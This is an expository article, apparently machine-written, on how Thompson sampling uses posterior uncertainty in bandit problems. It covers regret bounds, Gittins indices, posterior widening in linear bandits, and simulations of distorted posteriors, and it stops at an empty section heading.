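# Posterior uncertainty in Thompson sampling and bandit active learning, and what learned posterior samplers add

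## How does Thompson sampling use uncertainty to choose an arm?

Thompson sampling is a method for choosing repeatedly among options of uncertain quality. The player keeps a probability distribution over how good each option might be and updates it by Bayes' rule as results come in. For each choice, the player draws one set of values at random from that distribution and picks the option that is best under those values. William R. Thompson proposed the method in *Biometrika* in 1933, motivated by the problem of dividing patients between two treatments. Few people used it for the next seventy-odd years. Russo, Van Roy and colleagues (2017), in *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling*, attribute its revival partly to two influential articles on its strong empirical performance, and list Microsoft, Google, LinkedIn and Netflix among the companies that have since used it.

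All the exploration in Thompson sampling comes from the spread of the posterior distribution. A player whose distribution is too narrow will tend to explore too little, and one whose distribution is too wide will waste choices on poor options. Exact Bayesian calculation is easy only in a few simple models, so elsewhere people rely on approximations. Some of the newest are neural networks trained in advance on many similar problems.

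### The bandit problem and regret

The usual setting is the multi-armed bandit, in which a gambler faces $K$ slot-machine levers, called arms. Arm $k$ pays a random amount with a fixed mean $\theta_k$, which is unknown to the gambler. In each round $t$, the gambler pulls one arm, $A_t$, and sees only that arm's payout. In the simplest version, the Bernoulli bandit, every payout is 1 (a success) or 0 (a failure), and $\theta_k$ is the probability of success. The arms might be drugs, with recovery as success, or banner advertisements, with a click as success.

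The gambler has to earn and learn with the same pulls. An arm with a good record is the safe choice now, but an arm with hardly any record might be better, and only pulling it will tell. Herbert Robbins gave the problem its modern form in 1952, and in 1985 Tze Leung Lai and Robbins introduced the measure of success that most later work uses, as Qu, Namkoong and Zeevi (2025), in *A Broader View of Thompson Sampling*, recount. That measure is regret, the expected reward lost by not having played the best arm throughout:

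$$\text{Regret}(T) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\max_k \theta_k - \theta_{A_t}\right)\right].$$

If two arms have mean rewards of 0.6 and 0.8, every pull of the first adds 0.2 to regret, whatever reward that pull returns. A player who keeps giving the worse arm a fixed share of the pulls has linear regret, meaning that total regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Under a good method, total regret grows more slowly than that, and the average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

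The formula treats the averages $\theta_k$ as fixed. Bayesian regret instead assumes they are drawn from some distribution before play begins, and averages regret over those draws as well. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling* (Russo and Van Roy, 2014) studies this quantity. Because it is an average over many problems, Bayesian regret can be low even if the player does badly on a few rare ones.

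### From prior to posterior

The distribution from which nature draws the averages, or the player's best guess at it, is the prior. The likelihood is the probability of the observed payouts for each possible value of $\theta$. Bayes' rule multiplies the two and rescales the product so that it sums to one, which gives the posterior, the player's distribution after seeing the data:

$$p(\theta \mid \text{data}) \propto p(\text{data} \mid \theta)\, p(\theta).$$

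For some pairs of prior and likelihood the posterior belongs to the same family as the prior, so that updating amounts to changing a couple of numbers. Statisticians call such priors conjugate. For successes and failures the conjugate prior is the Beta distribution, a distribution on the interval from 0 to 1 with two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. After a pull of an arm with payout $r$ (1 or 0), the update for that arm is

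$$(\alpha, \beta) \leftarrow (\alpha + r,\ \beta + 1 - r).$$

The parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are in effect running counts of successes and failures. The mean is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$, and the distribution narrows as the counts grow. With the uniform prior Beta(1,1), every success rate is equally plausible at first, and an arm with $s$ successes and $f$ failures has the posterior Beta($s+1$, $f+1$).

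For payouts on a continuous scale the standard choice is Gaussian. Suppose that payouts scatter around $\theta_k$ with a known variance $\sigma^2$, and that the player's current distribution for $\theta_k$ is normal with mean $\mu$ and variance $v$. After a payout $r$ the new values are

$$v' = \left(\frac{1}{v} + \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\right)^{-1}, \qquad \mu' = v'\left(\frac{\mu}{v} + \frac{r}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

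The rule adds the precisions (the reciprocals of the variances) and averages the means, weighted by precision. With a prior of mean 0 and variance 1, noise of variance 1, and four pulls that average 0.5, the posterior has mean 0.4 and variance 0.2. With a flat prior, the posterior is a normal distribution around the sample average with variance $\sigma^2/n$ after $n$ pulls. *Deceptive Exploration in Multi-armed Bandits* (2025) uses this case. In both cases, the payouts do not affect the variance, which depends on the number of pulls and the noise level the player assumed. If that noise level is wrong, the variance is wrong too, and widely scattered payouts will not increase it.

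### The algorithm, and why it matches probabilities

With a posterior in hand, each round of Thompson sampling takes three steps.

1. Draw one value $\theta'_k$ for every arm from the current posterior.
2. Pull the arm with the largest drawn value.
3. Observe the payout and update the posterior by Bayes' rule.

The player can draw each arm's average reward separately if the arms are independent. But when results from one arm also give information about another, as with two doses of one drug, the player has to draw all the averages together from their joint posterior.

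A greedy player differs only in step 1, where it uses each arm's posterior mean instead of a random draw. Russo and colleagues illustrate the difference with three arms. The first two have had 1,000 pulls each, with 600 and 400 successes, and the third has had 5 pulls with 2 successes. The greedy player takes the first arm and will probably keep taking it forever. A common fix, $\epsilon$-greedy exploration, picks an arm at random in a small fixed share of rounds. It therefore explores the second arm as often as the third, even though the second has practically no chance of being best and there is still something to learn about the third. Thompson sampling picks the three arms with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18.

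Those figures are also the posterior probabilities that each arm is the best one. This holds in general, and the reason takes only a few lines. Fix everything the player has seen so far. Given that history, the true averages $\theta$ follow the posterior, because that is what a posterior is. The drawn averages $\theta'$ follow the same posterior, because that is where the player drew them. The best arm $A^*$ is the arm with the largest entry of $\theta$, and the chosen arm $A_t$ is the arm with the largest entry of $\theta'$. Applying one operation to two quantities with the same distribution gives results with the same distribution, so for every arm $a$

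$$P(A_t = a \mid \text{history}) = P(A^* = a \mid \text{history}).$$

This is why the method is also called probability matching. The probabilities on the right come from the player's posterior, so if the posterior is wrong, the method will match the wrong probabilities.

Russo and colleagues warn against misreading step 1, in which the player draws a plausible success rate for each arm, not a plausible outcome. Suppose the player knows that two arms have success rates of 0.6 and 0.4. The drawn rates are then always 0.6 and 0.4, so the player always chooses the better arm. If the player instead drew a success or failure for each arm and broke ties with a fair coin, they would keep choosing the worse arm in 40% of rounds, and regret would grow linearly.

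Upper confidence bound (UCB) methods, the main alternative, compute a confidence interval for each arm's average reward and pull the arm with the highest upper bound, without any random draw. An arm can be chosen because its past rewards were high or because it has been pulled only a few times, which leaves its interval wide.

### A worked example

Arm A has given 6 successes in 10 pulls, and arm B has never been pulled. With uniform priors on both, A's posterior is Beta(7,5), with mean 7/12 ≈ 0.583, and B's is still Beta(1,1), with mean 0.5.

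The greedy player compares 0.583 with 0.5 and pulls A. If the player breaks ties in A's favour, B gets no pull unless A's mean falls below 0.5. With true rates of 0.6 for A and 0.8 for B, this happens only if A's future pulls at some point include three more failures than successes, which has probability $(0.4/0.6)^3$, or about 30%. In the other 70% or so of cases, the player never pulls B and loses 0.2 per round on average, indefinitely.

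Under Thompson sampling the chance of pulling B is the chance that a draw from B's uniform distribution exceeds a draw from A's posterior. A uniform draw exceeds any given value $x$ with probability $1-x$. Averaging over A's posterior gives

$$P(\theta'_B > \theta'_A) = 1 - \frac{7}{12} = \frac{5}{12} = 0.417.$$

Thompson's 1933 formula, a ratio of sums of binomial coefficients, also gives 5/12. *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials* (Sokolova, Sokolov and Polson, 2026) reproduces the formula.

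*On the Theory of Apportionment* (1935) describes how Thompson, who had no computer, made the draws with ball bearings. He dulled some in a copper sulphate bath to serve as "black", then shook the balls into a line in the folded lid of a cardboard box. For the present case he would have used eleven white balls (one more than A's pulls) and one black ball (one more than B's), and chosen A if at least five whites, one more than A's failures, came before the black. The black ball is equally likely to land in any of the twelve places, and seven of them have at least five whites ahead, so A's chance is 7/12. He also tested the method on invented treatments. When one always failed and the other failed half the time, the one that always failed received 5, 9, 7 and 5 of the 40 patients in four runs, compared with 20 under an even split.

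Pulling B lowers the expected payout on that round by 0.083, and the player does it with probability 0.417, so exploring lowers the payout by 0.035 on average. The chance of picking the worse arm also rises, from 0.417 for the greedy player to $2 \times \frac{7}{12} \times \frac{5}{12} = 0.486$. Thompson knew this calculation but defended his rule because it makes the risk of wrongly assigning a patient to A equal to the risk of wrongly assigning one to B. His larger motive, which Sokolova and colleagues quote, was "a considerable saving of individuals otherwise sacrificed to the inferior treatment". That saving comes from later patients, who benefit from what was learned from earlier ones.

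Now let the posterior for B be wrong. Some faulty calculation reports B's rate as exactly 0.5, with no spread at all. The mean has not changed, and B wins only when A's draw falls below 0.5. For Beta(7,5) this probability equals the chance of at least seven heads in eleven tosses of a fair coin:

$$\frac{330 + 165 + 55 + 11 + 1}{2048} = \frac{562}{2048} = 0.274.$$

The probability of pulling B next has dropped by about a third, from 0.417 to 0.274, only because the width of B's distribution is wrong. Further rewards from B will not correct the error, because Bayes' rule does not change a distribution concentrated on one point.

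Clinical trials often adjust these probabilities. Sokolova and colleagues describe a version by Peter Thall and Kyle Wathen that raises each arm's probability of being best to a power $\tau$ and rescales the results. A power of 1 gives Thompson's rule, and 0 gives equal randomisation. With a very large power, the current leader is always chosen. With $\tau = 1/2$, B's chance in the example rises from 0.417 to 0.458. *Bayesian adaptive randomization in the I-SPY2 sequential multiple assignment randomized trial* (2025) uses the same principle in a breast cancer trial, where a treatment's randomisation probability increases with its posterior probability of being the best available.

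### Two kinds of uncertainty, and calibration

The faulty version of B and the correct one have the same posterior predictive distribution for B's first pull. This is the forecast of the next outcome averaged over the posterior, and here it gives a 50% chance of success. The source of the uncertainty differs, however. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited data and shrinks as data arrive; here it is the spread of the posterior over $\theta_B$. Aleatoric uncertainty is the randomness that would remain if the player knew $\theta_B$ exactly, and further pulls do not reduce it. For a success-or-failure payout, the variance of the next outcome is the sum of an epistemic part and an aleatoric part. The total is 1/4 for both versions. For the correct B, 1/12 is epistemic and 1/6 is aleatoric, while for the faulty B all of it is aleatoric. Thompson sampling treats the two versions differently because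 it draws from the epistemic part only.

The terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" are less clear-cut outside the bandit. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) complain that machine-learning researchers use each term for several different mathematical quantities and then confuse them. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on classifiers, also notes that measuring additional features can reduce aleatoric uncertainty. If a drug works for the young and fails for the old, recording each patient's age lets a doctor predict outcomes that had looked like noise. With a fixed set of arms and a stated model of the payouts, though, the division between the two kinds of uncertainty is exact.

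Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. For example, 95% intervals for many unknown quantities are calibrated if about 95% of them contain the true value. An exact posterior is calibrated when the problems are drawn from the prior. With a uniform prior, six successes in ten pulls give the posterior Beta(7,5), which puts 95% of its probability between 0.31 and 0.83. If the true success rates of many arms are drawn uniformly, about 95% of the arms that give six successes in ten pulls have a true rate in that range.

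The faulty B's probabilities can be calibrated for outcomes but wrong about the arms' success rates. Over many untried arms with uniformly drawn rates, B's forecast of a 50% chance of success on the first pull is perfectly calibrated, because half of those pulls succeed. But B also claims that each arm's rate is exactly 0.5, which is almost always false. Checking only the outcome of one pull per arm would not reveal this error.

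### Learning about the arms instead of earning from them

In some bandit problems, the rewards collected during sampling do not matter. For example, a laboratory that tests ten compounds to choose one for a large trial wants to know which is best at the end, and poor results along the way do no harm. Choosing observations for the information they provide is called active learning, and its most common form in bandits is best-arm identification.

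With the same posterior, the best arm to pull next depends on whether the player wants payouts or information. In the example, one more pull of B reduces the variance of B's posterior by 0.028 on average, while one more pull of A reduces A's by 0.0014. A player who only wants to know which arm is better should therefore pull B next, but Thompson sampling still pulls A more often than not. This mismatch grows with time. Once the posterior gives one arm a 95% chance of being best, Thompson sampling pulls it 95% of the time, and the other arms share the remaining 5% of pulls even though one of them could still prove better. *Simple Bayesian Algorithms for Best-Arm Identification* (2016) proposes, among other rules, randomising between the two arms with the highest posterior probability of being best, so that the runner-up keeps getting measurements.

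## What does an exact posterior guarantee, and is it the best distribution to sample from?

When the payouts count, Thompson sampling with an exact posterior has two kinds of guarantee. Frequentist guarantees hold for any fixed set of arm means, whether or not the prior is right. Bayesian guarantees hold on average over problems drawn from the player's prior. Neither implies that the exact posterior is the best distribution to sample from, and in several settings researchers have found better ones.

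### The least regret any method can have

A good player cannot stop pulling the worse-looking arms altogether, because bad luck can make the best arm look poor. Lai and Robbins calculated in 1985 how many pulls the worse arms must get. Their bound covers every consistent method, meaning one whose regret grows more slowly than any power of $T$ on every problem. (Consistency rules out the player who always pulls the first arm and has no regret when that arm happens to be the best.) Let $\theta^*$ be the highest mean and $N_a(T)$ the number of pulls that a worse arm $a$ gets in $T$ rounds. For success-or-failure payouts, Kaufmann, Korda and Munos (2012), in *Thompson Sampling*, state a bound equivalent to

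$$\mathbb{E}[N_a(T)] \ge \frac{1-o(1)}{\mathrm{kl}(\theta_a,\theta^*)}\,\ln T, \qquad \mathrm{kl}(p,q) = p\,\big(\ln p-\ln q\big) + (1-p)\big(\ln(1-p)-\ln(1-q)\big),$$

where $o(1)$ stands for a quantity that shrinks to zero as $T$ grows.

The function kl is the KL divergence between two success rates. It measures the average evidence, in nats, that one pull of an arm with rate $p$ gives against the rate $q$. After $n$ pulls of arm $a$, the results are about $e^{-n\,\mathrm{kl}}$ times as probable under the rate $\theta^*$ as under the arm's true rate. A player who drops the arm while this factor is well above $1/T$ will drop it too often in problems where it is the best, and each such mistake adds regret of order $T$. Setting the factor equal to $1/T$ gives $n = \ln T/\mathrm{kl}$.

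With success rates of 0.6 and 0.8, kl is 0.105, so the worse arm needs about $9.6 \ln T$ pulls. Over 10,000 rounds, that is about 88 pulls and a regret of 17.6. Both figures include only the leading term, which becomes exact as $T$ grows.

Thompson sampling reaches this limit. Kaufmann and colleagues proved it for success-or-failure payouts and uniform priors, settling a question that had been open since 1933. In the same year Agrawal and Goyal (2012), in *Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling*, gave another proof, with the bound

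$$\text{Regret}(T) \le (1+\epsilon)\sum_{a:\,\theta_a<\theta^*} \frac{\theta^*-\theta_a}{\mathrm{kl}(\theta_a,\theta^*)}\ln T + O\!\left(\frac{K}{\epsilon^2}\right)$$

for any small $\epsilon > 0$. For comparison, the leading term in the standard guarantee for UCB1, an early upper-confidence-bound method, is 368 in the example above. The logarithmic bound is useless when two arms are nearly equal, because kl is then close to zero. For that case Agrawal and Goyal proved a bound of order $\sqrt{KT\ln T}$ that does not depend on the gaps between arms. No method can do better than order $\sqrt{KT}$ on every problem. *Thompson Sampling for 1-Dimensional Exponential Family Bandits* (2013) extends the asymptotic result to a wider family of payout distributions, with a particular choice of prior.

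None of these proofs assumes that the success rates are drawn from a uniform distribution. The prior serves only to produce a suitable amount of randomness.

The hard part of the proofs is showing that the best arm does not get stuck with too few pulls. Agrawal and Goyal fix a threshold between the means of a worse arm and the best arm, and let $p$ be the probability that the best arm's draw exceeds it. While the worse arm's observed mean and draw are both below the threshold, the player is at most $(1-p)/p$ times as likely to pull it as the best arm. This bound is 1 when $p = 0.5$ and 99 when $p = 0.01$. An unlucky start can push the best arm's posterior down and make $p$ small, and $p$ then stays the same until the player pulls that arm again. How soon that happens depends on the upper tail of the posterior for an arm with few pulls. The exact Beta posterior has enough probability there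 to keep the average wait short.

### The information-ratio proof

Russo and Van Roy bound the Bayesian regret with a short argument from information theory. They assume that nature draws the problem from the player's prior, that the player updates exactly, and that payouts lie between 0 and 1. At the start of a round, let $p_a$ be the posterior probability that arm $a$ is the best arm $A^*$. The entropy

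$$H(A^*) = -\sum_a p_a \ln p_a$$

measures the player's uncertainty about which arm is best. It is zero if one arm is certainly the best, and $\ln K$ if all $K$ arms are equally likely to be. The information gain $I_t$ is the amount by which the player expects this entropy to fall after seeing the payout of round $t$. With $\Delta_t$ for the expected regret in round $t$, given the history, the information ratio is

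$$\Gamma_t = \frac{\Delta_t^2}{I_t}.$$

If the ratio is small, the player can expect to lose a lot in a round only when that round also reveals a lot about which arm is best.

The proof begins by rewriting the top and bottom of the ratio. Let $Y_a$ be the payout of arm $a$, and let $D_{ab} = \mathbb{E}[Y_a \mid A^*=b] - \mathbb{E}[Y_a]$ be the change in arm $a$'s expected payout on learning that arm $b$ is the best. Then

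$$\Delta_t = \sum_a p_a\,\mathbb{E}[Y_a\mid A^*=a] - \sum_a P(A_t=a)\,\mathbb{E}[Y_a] = \sum_a p_a D_{aa}.$$

This is where exact probability matching enters. The two sums combine only because the probability of pulling each arm, $P(A_t=a)$, equals its probability of being the best, $p_a$. The same substitution turns the information gain into

$$I_t = \sum_{a,b} p_a p_b\, \mathrm{KL}\big(P(Y_a\mid A^*=b)\,\|\,P(Y_a)\big).$$

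The next step bounds the ratio:

$$\Delta_t^2 \le K\sum_a p_a^2 D_{aa}^2 \le K\sum_{a,b} p_a p_b D_{ab}^2 \le \frac{K}{2}\, I_t.$$

The first inequality is Cauchy-Schwarz, and the second adds nonnegative terms. The third is Pinsker's inequality, which implies that two payout distributions on $[0,1]$ whose means differ by $D$ have a KL divergence of at least $2D^2$. The ratio $\Gamma_t$ is therefore at most $K/2$.

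It remains to sum over the rounds. Since $\Delta_t = \sqrt{\Gamma_t I_t}$,

$$\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^T \Delta_t \le \sqrt{\tfrac{K}{2}}\;\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^T\sqrt{I_t} \le \sqrt{\tfrac{K}{2}\,T\;\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^T I_t} \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}KT\,H(A^*)} \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}KT\ln K}.$$

The second inequality is Cauchy-Schwarz again. The third holds because the entropy starts at $H(A^*)$ and cannot fall below zero, so the player can gain at most $H(A^*)$ of information in total.

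With ten arms and 10,000 rounds, the bound is 339, or 0.034 per round. An informative prior lowers it. If one arm has a 90% prior chance of being best and the other nine share the rest equally, the entropy is 0.54 instead of 2.30, and the bound falls to 165.

The summing step does not depend on matching. *Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning and Satisficing Thompson Sampling* (2017) explains that every algorithm satisfies a bound of this form in terms of its own average information ratio. Matching is used only to keep that ratio below $K/2$. If a faulty posterior leads the player to pull only an arm whose mean is already known exactly, the information gain is zero, and the ratio is infinite whenever the regret is positive.

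The result is close to the best possible because, for any $K$ and $T$, there is a prior under which every method has an expected regret of at least $\sqrt{KT}/20$. *A Bit Better?* (2021) removes the factor $\ln K$ from the upper bound by measuring information differently, which gives a smaller bound when there are 55 or more arms. All of these results concern the order of growth, so other methods could still beat Thompson sampling by a constant factor.

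### Bayes-optimal play and Gittins indices

Thompson sampling does not minimise Bayesian regret, even with an exact posterior and the right prior. In the earlier example, arm A has posterior Beta(7,5) and the untried arm B has Beta(1,1). If only one round is left, there is no reason to explore, so the player should pull A, but Thompson sampling still pulls B with probability 0.417.

A player with two rounds left should also start with A, because the best plan that starts with A has an expected total of 1.167, compared with 1.125 for the best plan that starts with B. With three rounds left, starting with B is slightly better, at 1.764 compared with 1.761, because the player now has time to benefit from a success on B. The Bayes-optimal choice depends on how many rounds remain, but Thompson sampling pulls B with the same probability in all three cases.

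Dynamic programming finds the optimal plan by working backwards from the last round through every possible sequence of results. Russo and Van Roy describe this as intractable for problems of practical interest, and treat Thompson sampling as a simple heuristic to use instead.

John Gittins found a shortcut for one important case in the 1970s. It applies when the arms are independent, the prior is known and the player discounts future payouts geometrically, so that a payout $k$ rounds ahead counts for $\gamma^k$ of its value. Each arm then gets a single number, its Gittins index, which depends only on that arm's posterior:

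$$G_a = \sup_{\tau\ge1} \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1}\gamma^t Y_{a,t}\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1}\gamma^t\right]}.$$

Here $\tau$ is any rule for when to stop pulling the arm, based on its results so far. The index is the highest average payout per discounted round that the player can get from the arm by choosing when to stop. The optimal player always pulls the arm with the highest index.

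An uncertain arm has an index above its mean because the player can drop it if it does badly. Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$ and the player pulls arm B once, then keeps it forever after a success or drops it after a failure. The expected discounted reward is $0.5 + 0.5\times 9\times\frac{2}{3} = 3.5$ over an expected $1 + 0.5\times 9 = 5.5$ discounted rounds, an average of about 0.636. B's index is therefore at least 0.636, although its mean is 0.5.

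Gittins' method and Thompson sampling use the same posterior, but Gittins' method turns the uncertainty into a fixed bonus that reflects how much the future matters, while Thompson sampling uses it to randomize its choices and ignores the future. Gittins' method is no longer optimal in general when pulling one arm gives information about another, as is usual in large problems.

### Widening the posterior in linear bandits

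In a linear bandit, each arm has a vector $x$ of $d$ known features, and its mean payout is $x\cdot w$ for an unknown weight vector $w$, so pulling one arm gives information about the others. With a Gaussian prior and Gaussian noise, the posterior for $w$ is a normal distribution that is easy to sample. Russo and Van Roy's proof also applies here. The information ratio is at most $d/2$, however many arms there are, which gives a Bayesian regret of order $d\sqrt{T}$ up to logarithmic factors.

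Guarantees for every fixed $w$ are harder to get. Agrawal and Goyal (2012), in *Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits with Linear Payoffs*, obtained one by sampling from a distribution much wider than the posterior. They multiply its standard deviation by

$$v = R\sqrt{9d\ln(T/\delta)},$$

where $R$ describes the size of the noise and $\delta$ is the probability with which the guarantee may fail. With $R=1$, 50 features, 10,000 rounds and $\delta = 0.05$, the factor is 74. Their regret bound is of order $d^{3/2}\sqrt{T}$ when there are many arms. The lower bound is of order $d\sqrt{T}$, so with 50 features the guarantee is worse by a factor of about 7.

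The proof needs a constant probability that the player's draw gives the best arm an estimated reward at least as high as its true reward. The error in the estimate of $w$ grows in length as $\sqrt{d}$, and in the worst case all of it lies in the direction of the best arm. A random draw also deviates from the estimate by a length of order $\sqrt{d}$, but in a random direction, so very little of the deviation raises that arm's estimated reward. Widening the distribution by a factor of $\sqrt{d}$ compensates for this.

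*On Worst-case Regret of Linear Thompson Sampling* (Hamidi and Bayati, 2020) shows that the widening is not just an artefact of the proof. In the simplest example, an adversary who knows $w$ and the player's estimate offers two arms each round. One is the zero vector, which has zero mean reward. The other is better but looks worse because it points along the error in the estimate. Without the widening, the player almost always pulls the zero arm, learns nothing, and faces the same choice again. This can last for a number of rounds exponential in $d$.

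Their formal examples have no adversary, but the player's model is wrong. In one, the player assumes that the prior and the noise both have variance 1, when the true variances differ from each other. The first rounds offer the features in pairs. The player sees each feature of a pair once, then pulls whichever has the larger draw. This extra pull shifts the estimates on average, which it would not do under the right model, and the shifts add up over the pairs. The remaining rounds offer the zero vector and an arm that points against the accumulated bias.

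The failure can happen even if the payouts have no noise, which is less than the player assumes, but it takes many features. With a prior variance of 1 and zero noise, Hamidi and Bayati's formula gives an average estimate for the last arm of $-0.054\sqrt{m}$ after $m$ pairs, with a posterior standard deviation of 0.91 for any $m$. At that average estimate, the player still picks the arm in 28% of rounds when there are 100 pairs. With 10,000 pairs, the chance is about one in a billion, even though the arm is the better choice in about half of all problems.

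Their other example uses the same three arms in every round. One is good, one is bad but shares some features with the good arm, and one is the zero vector. The player's only essential mistake is to assume that the weights average zero when their true average is positive. If the player happens to try the bad arm first, its poor payout also lowers the estimate for the good arm, and the player then keeps choosing the zero arm for an exponentially long time.

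These examples do not contradict the Bayesian guarantee, which assumes the right prior and noise. Widening the posterior protects against errors in those assumptions, but it can add a lot of regret when that protection is not needed. Hamidi and Bayati also simulated an ordinary problem with 50 features and 100 random arms per round, comparing no widening, full widening and a milder rule that usually multiplies the standard deviation by 5. The milder rule's regret was much closer to that of no widening than to that of full widening. They prove a guarantee for this kind of rule if the best arm's direction varies enough and no direction is far more uncertain than the rest.

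The player can also keep the posterior but use it differently. The algorithm in Huang, Lam and Zhang (2024), *Bayesian Bandit Algorithms with Approximate Inference in Stochastic Linear Bandits*, pulls the arm with the highest posterior quantile instead of the highest random draw, and recovers the optimal regret order $d\sqrt{T}$.

### A bonus for optimistic models

Thompson sampling can explore too little even when the noise model is correct. *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits and Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, 2021) gives an example with two arms and $N$ candidate models, all equally likely at first. Arm 1 has a mean reward of 0.5 under every model, while arm 2 has a mean reward of 1 under the first model and at most 0.4 under the others.

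Suppose that the first model is true. The player pulls arm 2 only after drawing that model, which has probability $1/N$. Pulling arm 1 teaches nothing, since the models agree about it, so the posterior stays uniform. The regret after $T$ rounds is at least

$$0.5\,T\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)^T.$$

With 100,000 models and 100,000 rounds this comes to about 18,400, out of a possible 50,000.

The player's posterior is exact throughout, and the Bayesian regret is small because arm 2 is the worse arm in all but one of the 100,000 possible problems. The player is still too cautious by Bayesian standards. Trying arm 2 once at the start loses about 0.3 in reward on average. If one pull were enough to identify the model, the expected gain would be about 0.5, from a one-in-100,000 chance of earning an extra 0.5 in each of 100,000 rounds.

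Zhang's remedy changes the weight that each model gets. In the standard version, a round with features $x$, action $a$ and payout $r$ multiplies the weight of model $\theta$ by $\exp(-\eta(f(\theta,x,a)-r)^2)$, where $f$ is the payout that the model predicts and $\eta$ reflects the noise level. Feel-Good Thompson sampling multiplies it by

$$\exp\!\Big(-\eta\,(f(\theta,x,a)-r)^2 + \lambda\min\big(b,\ \max_{a'} f(\theta,x,a')\big)\Big).$$

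The extra term favours models that predict a high payout from their best action, up to a cap $b$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the bonus. In the example, the true model predicts 1 and the others predict 0.5, so each round multiplies the true model's weight relative to each of the others by $e^{0.5\lambda}$. With $\lambda = 1/\sqrt{T}$, the true model would have as much weight as all the others combined after about 7,300 rounds if the player had not tried arm 2 by then, but in practice the player tries it sooner.

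With this change, Zhang proves worst-case regret of order $d\sqrt{T}$ in linear bandits, again up to logarithmic factors. But the weights are no longer a posterior for the original model, because optimistic models gain weight without any evidence. The weights also lose the closed form that makes Gaussian posteriors easy to sample, so the player has to sample approximately. This approximation may undo the benefit. Anand and Liaw (2025) found in *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits* that larger bonuses helped when samples were accurate and hurt when sampling noise dominated.

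### Sampling less often

Ordinary multi-armed bandits need less random sampling than Thompson's rule prescribes. In *Thompson Sampling with Less Exploration is Fast and Optimal*, Jin, Yang and colleagues (2023) draw from the posterior in only a randomly chosen fraction $\epsilon$ of rounds and otherwise pull the arm with the best average so far. For Gaussian, Bernoulli, Poisson and Gamma payouts, they prove that the method's regret reaches the Lai-Robbins limit and also has the best possible order, $\sqrt{KT}$, without the extra logarithm in Agrawal and Goyal's bound.

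$\epsilon$-greedy also explores in a fixed fraction of rounds, but its regret is linear because it goes on picking arms at random forever, while posterior draws favour the worse arms less and less as evidence accumulates. A rough calculation shows why the fraction hardly matters in the long run. With $\epsilon = 0.1$ there are $T/10$ rounds with posterior draws, and $\ln(T/10) \approx \ln T - 2.3$, which has the same leading growth as $\ln T$. In a short problem the fraction could matter more, because a player who has wrongly dropped the best arm may wait ten times as long to try it again.

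Two related methods alter the draws. *MOTS* (Jin, Xu and colleagues) clips the posterior samples to achieve regret of order $\sqrt{KT}$. *Finite-Time Regret of Thompson Sampling Algorithms for Exponential Family Multi-Armed Bandits* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2022) replaces the posterior with a distribution designed to avoid underestimating the best arm.

### Two meanings of "accurate"

A sampler can be called accurate because its draws follow the exact posterior or because a player who uses it has low regret. With the right prior, sampling from the exact posterior is enough to achieve regret of nearly the best order, on average over problems. The reduced-exploration result shows that exact sampling is not necessary.

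In the earlier three-arm example, Thompson sampling pulls the arms with probabilities 0.82, 0 and 0.18. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the method of Jin, Yang and colleagues would change these to 0.982, 0 and 0.018. The total variation distance between the two distributions, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event, is 0.16. That is a serious error if the goal is to match the exact posterior, yet the method's long-run guarantee is at least as good as Thompson sampling's.

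Which standard matters depends on what the samples are for. Someone who cares only about regret can accept a distorted distribution, and may prefer one if the prior is in doubt. A clinical trial that reports the probability that a drug is the best available needs a faithful posterior, because a widened or optimistic one would give the wrong probability.

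## How does an error in the posterior turn into lost reward?

A player who draws from the wrong distribution can lose reward both in the current round and in later ones. If the faulty draws raise the chance of pulling the worse of two arms by 0.05, and the arms' mean rewards differ by 0.1, the player loses an extra 0.005 on average in that round. The player can lose reward later because the draw also determines which payout the player sees. A player who is wrongly sure that an arm is poor does not pull it, so the posterior for that arm does not change and the player repeats the mistake in the next round. The linear bandits of Hamidi and Bayati are an extreme case, in which the player keeps choosing an arm that reveals nothing.

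A posterior that is too wide makes the player pull poor arms more often than necessary. Each pull still returns a payout, so the estimates keep improving, but the player loses reward by gathering information they no longer need.

### Two arms and a misleading prior

*Thompson Sampling with Approximate Inference* (Phan, Abbasi-Yadkori and Domke, 2019) compares the two errors in a small simulation. Arm 1 has a mean reward of 0.6 and arm 2 has a mean reward of 0.5, both with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.2. The prior ranks the arms in the wrong order, with means of 0.1 for arm 1 and 0.9 for arm 2, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. One player samples from the exact posterior. A second multiplies the posterior's standard deviation by 4.5 before sampling, and a third multiplies it by 0.3. All three update the posterior correctly on the rewards they observe. The results are averages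 over 1,000 simulations of 100 rounds each.

Both distorted players had higher regret than the exact one. The narrow player mostly pulled arm 2, and at the end its posterior still did not clearly favor either arm. The wide player's posterior clearly favored arm 1 by then, much as the exact player's did.

A rough calculation shows why. After some pulls of arm 2, the player knows that arm 2's mean is about 0.5, so it tries arm 1 for the first time only when arm 1's draw exceeds 0.5. Under the exact posterior, that draw has to be 0.8 standard deviations above its mean, which happens 21% of the time. For the narrow player it has to be 2.7 standard deviations above, which happens 0.4% of the time, so the narrow player will probably never try arm 1 in the 100 rounds. The wide player tries it 43% of the time but loses more reward later. Once each arm has had 50 pulls, and if the averages are close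 to the true means, the wide player pulls the worse arm in 29% of rounds, compared with 0.6% for the exact player.

Phan and colleagues then swapped the players' data. The wide player's regret hardly changed when it drew from a posterior built on the exact player's data. Exact sampling from a posterior built on the wide player's data did as well as ordinary Thompson sampling, so all of the wide player's loss came from its own draws. The narrow player's regret fell a lot when it used the exact player's data, so much of its loss came from what it had failed to learn. Adding a uniformly random pull with probability $1/t$ in round $t$ lowered the narrow player's regret but did not help the wide player.

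### Measuring the error

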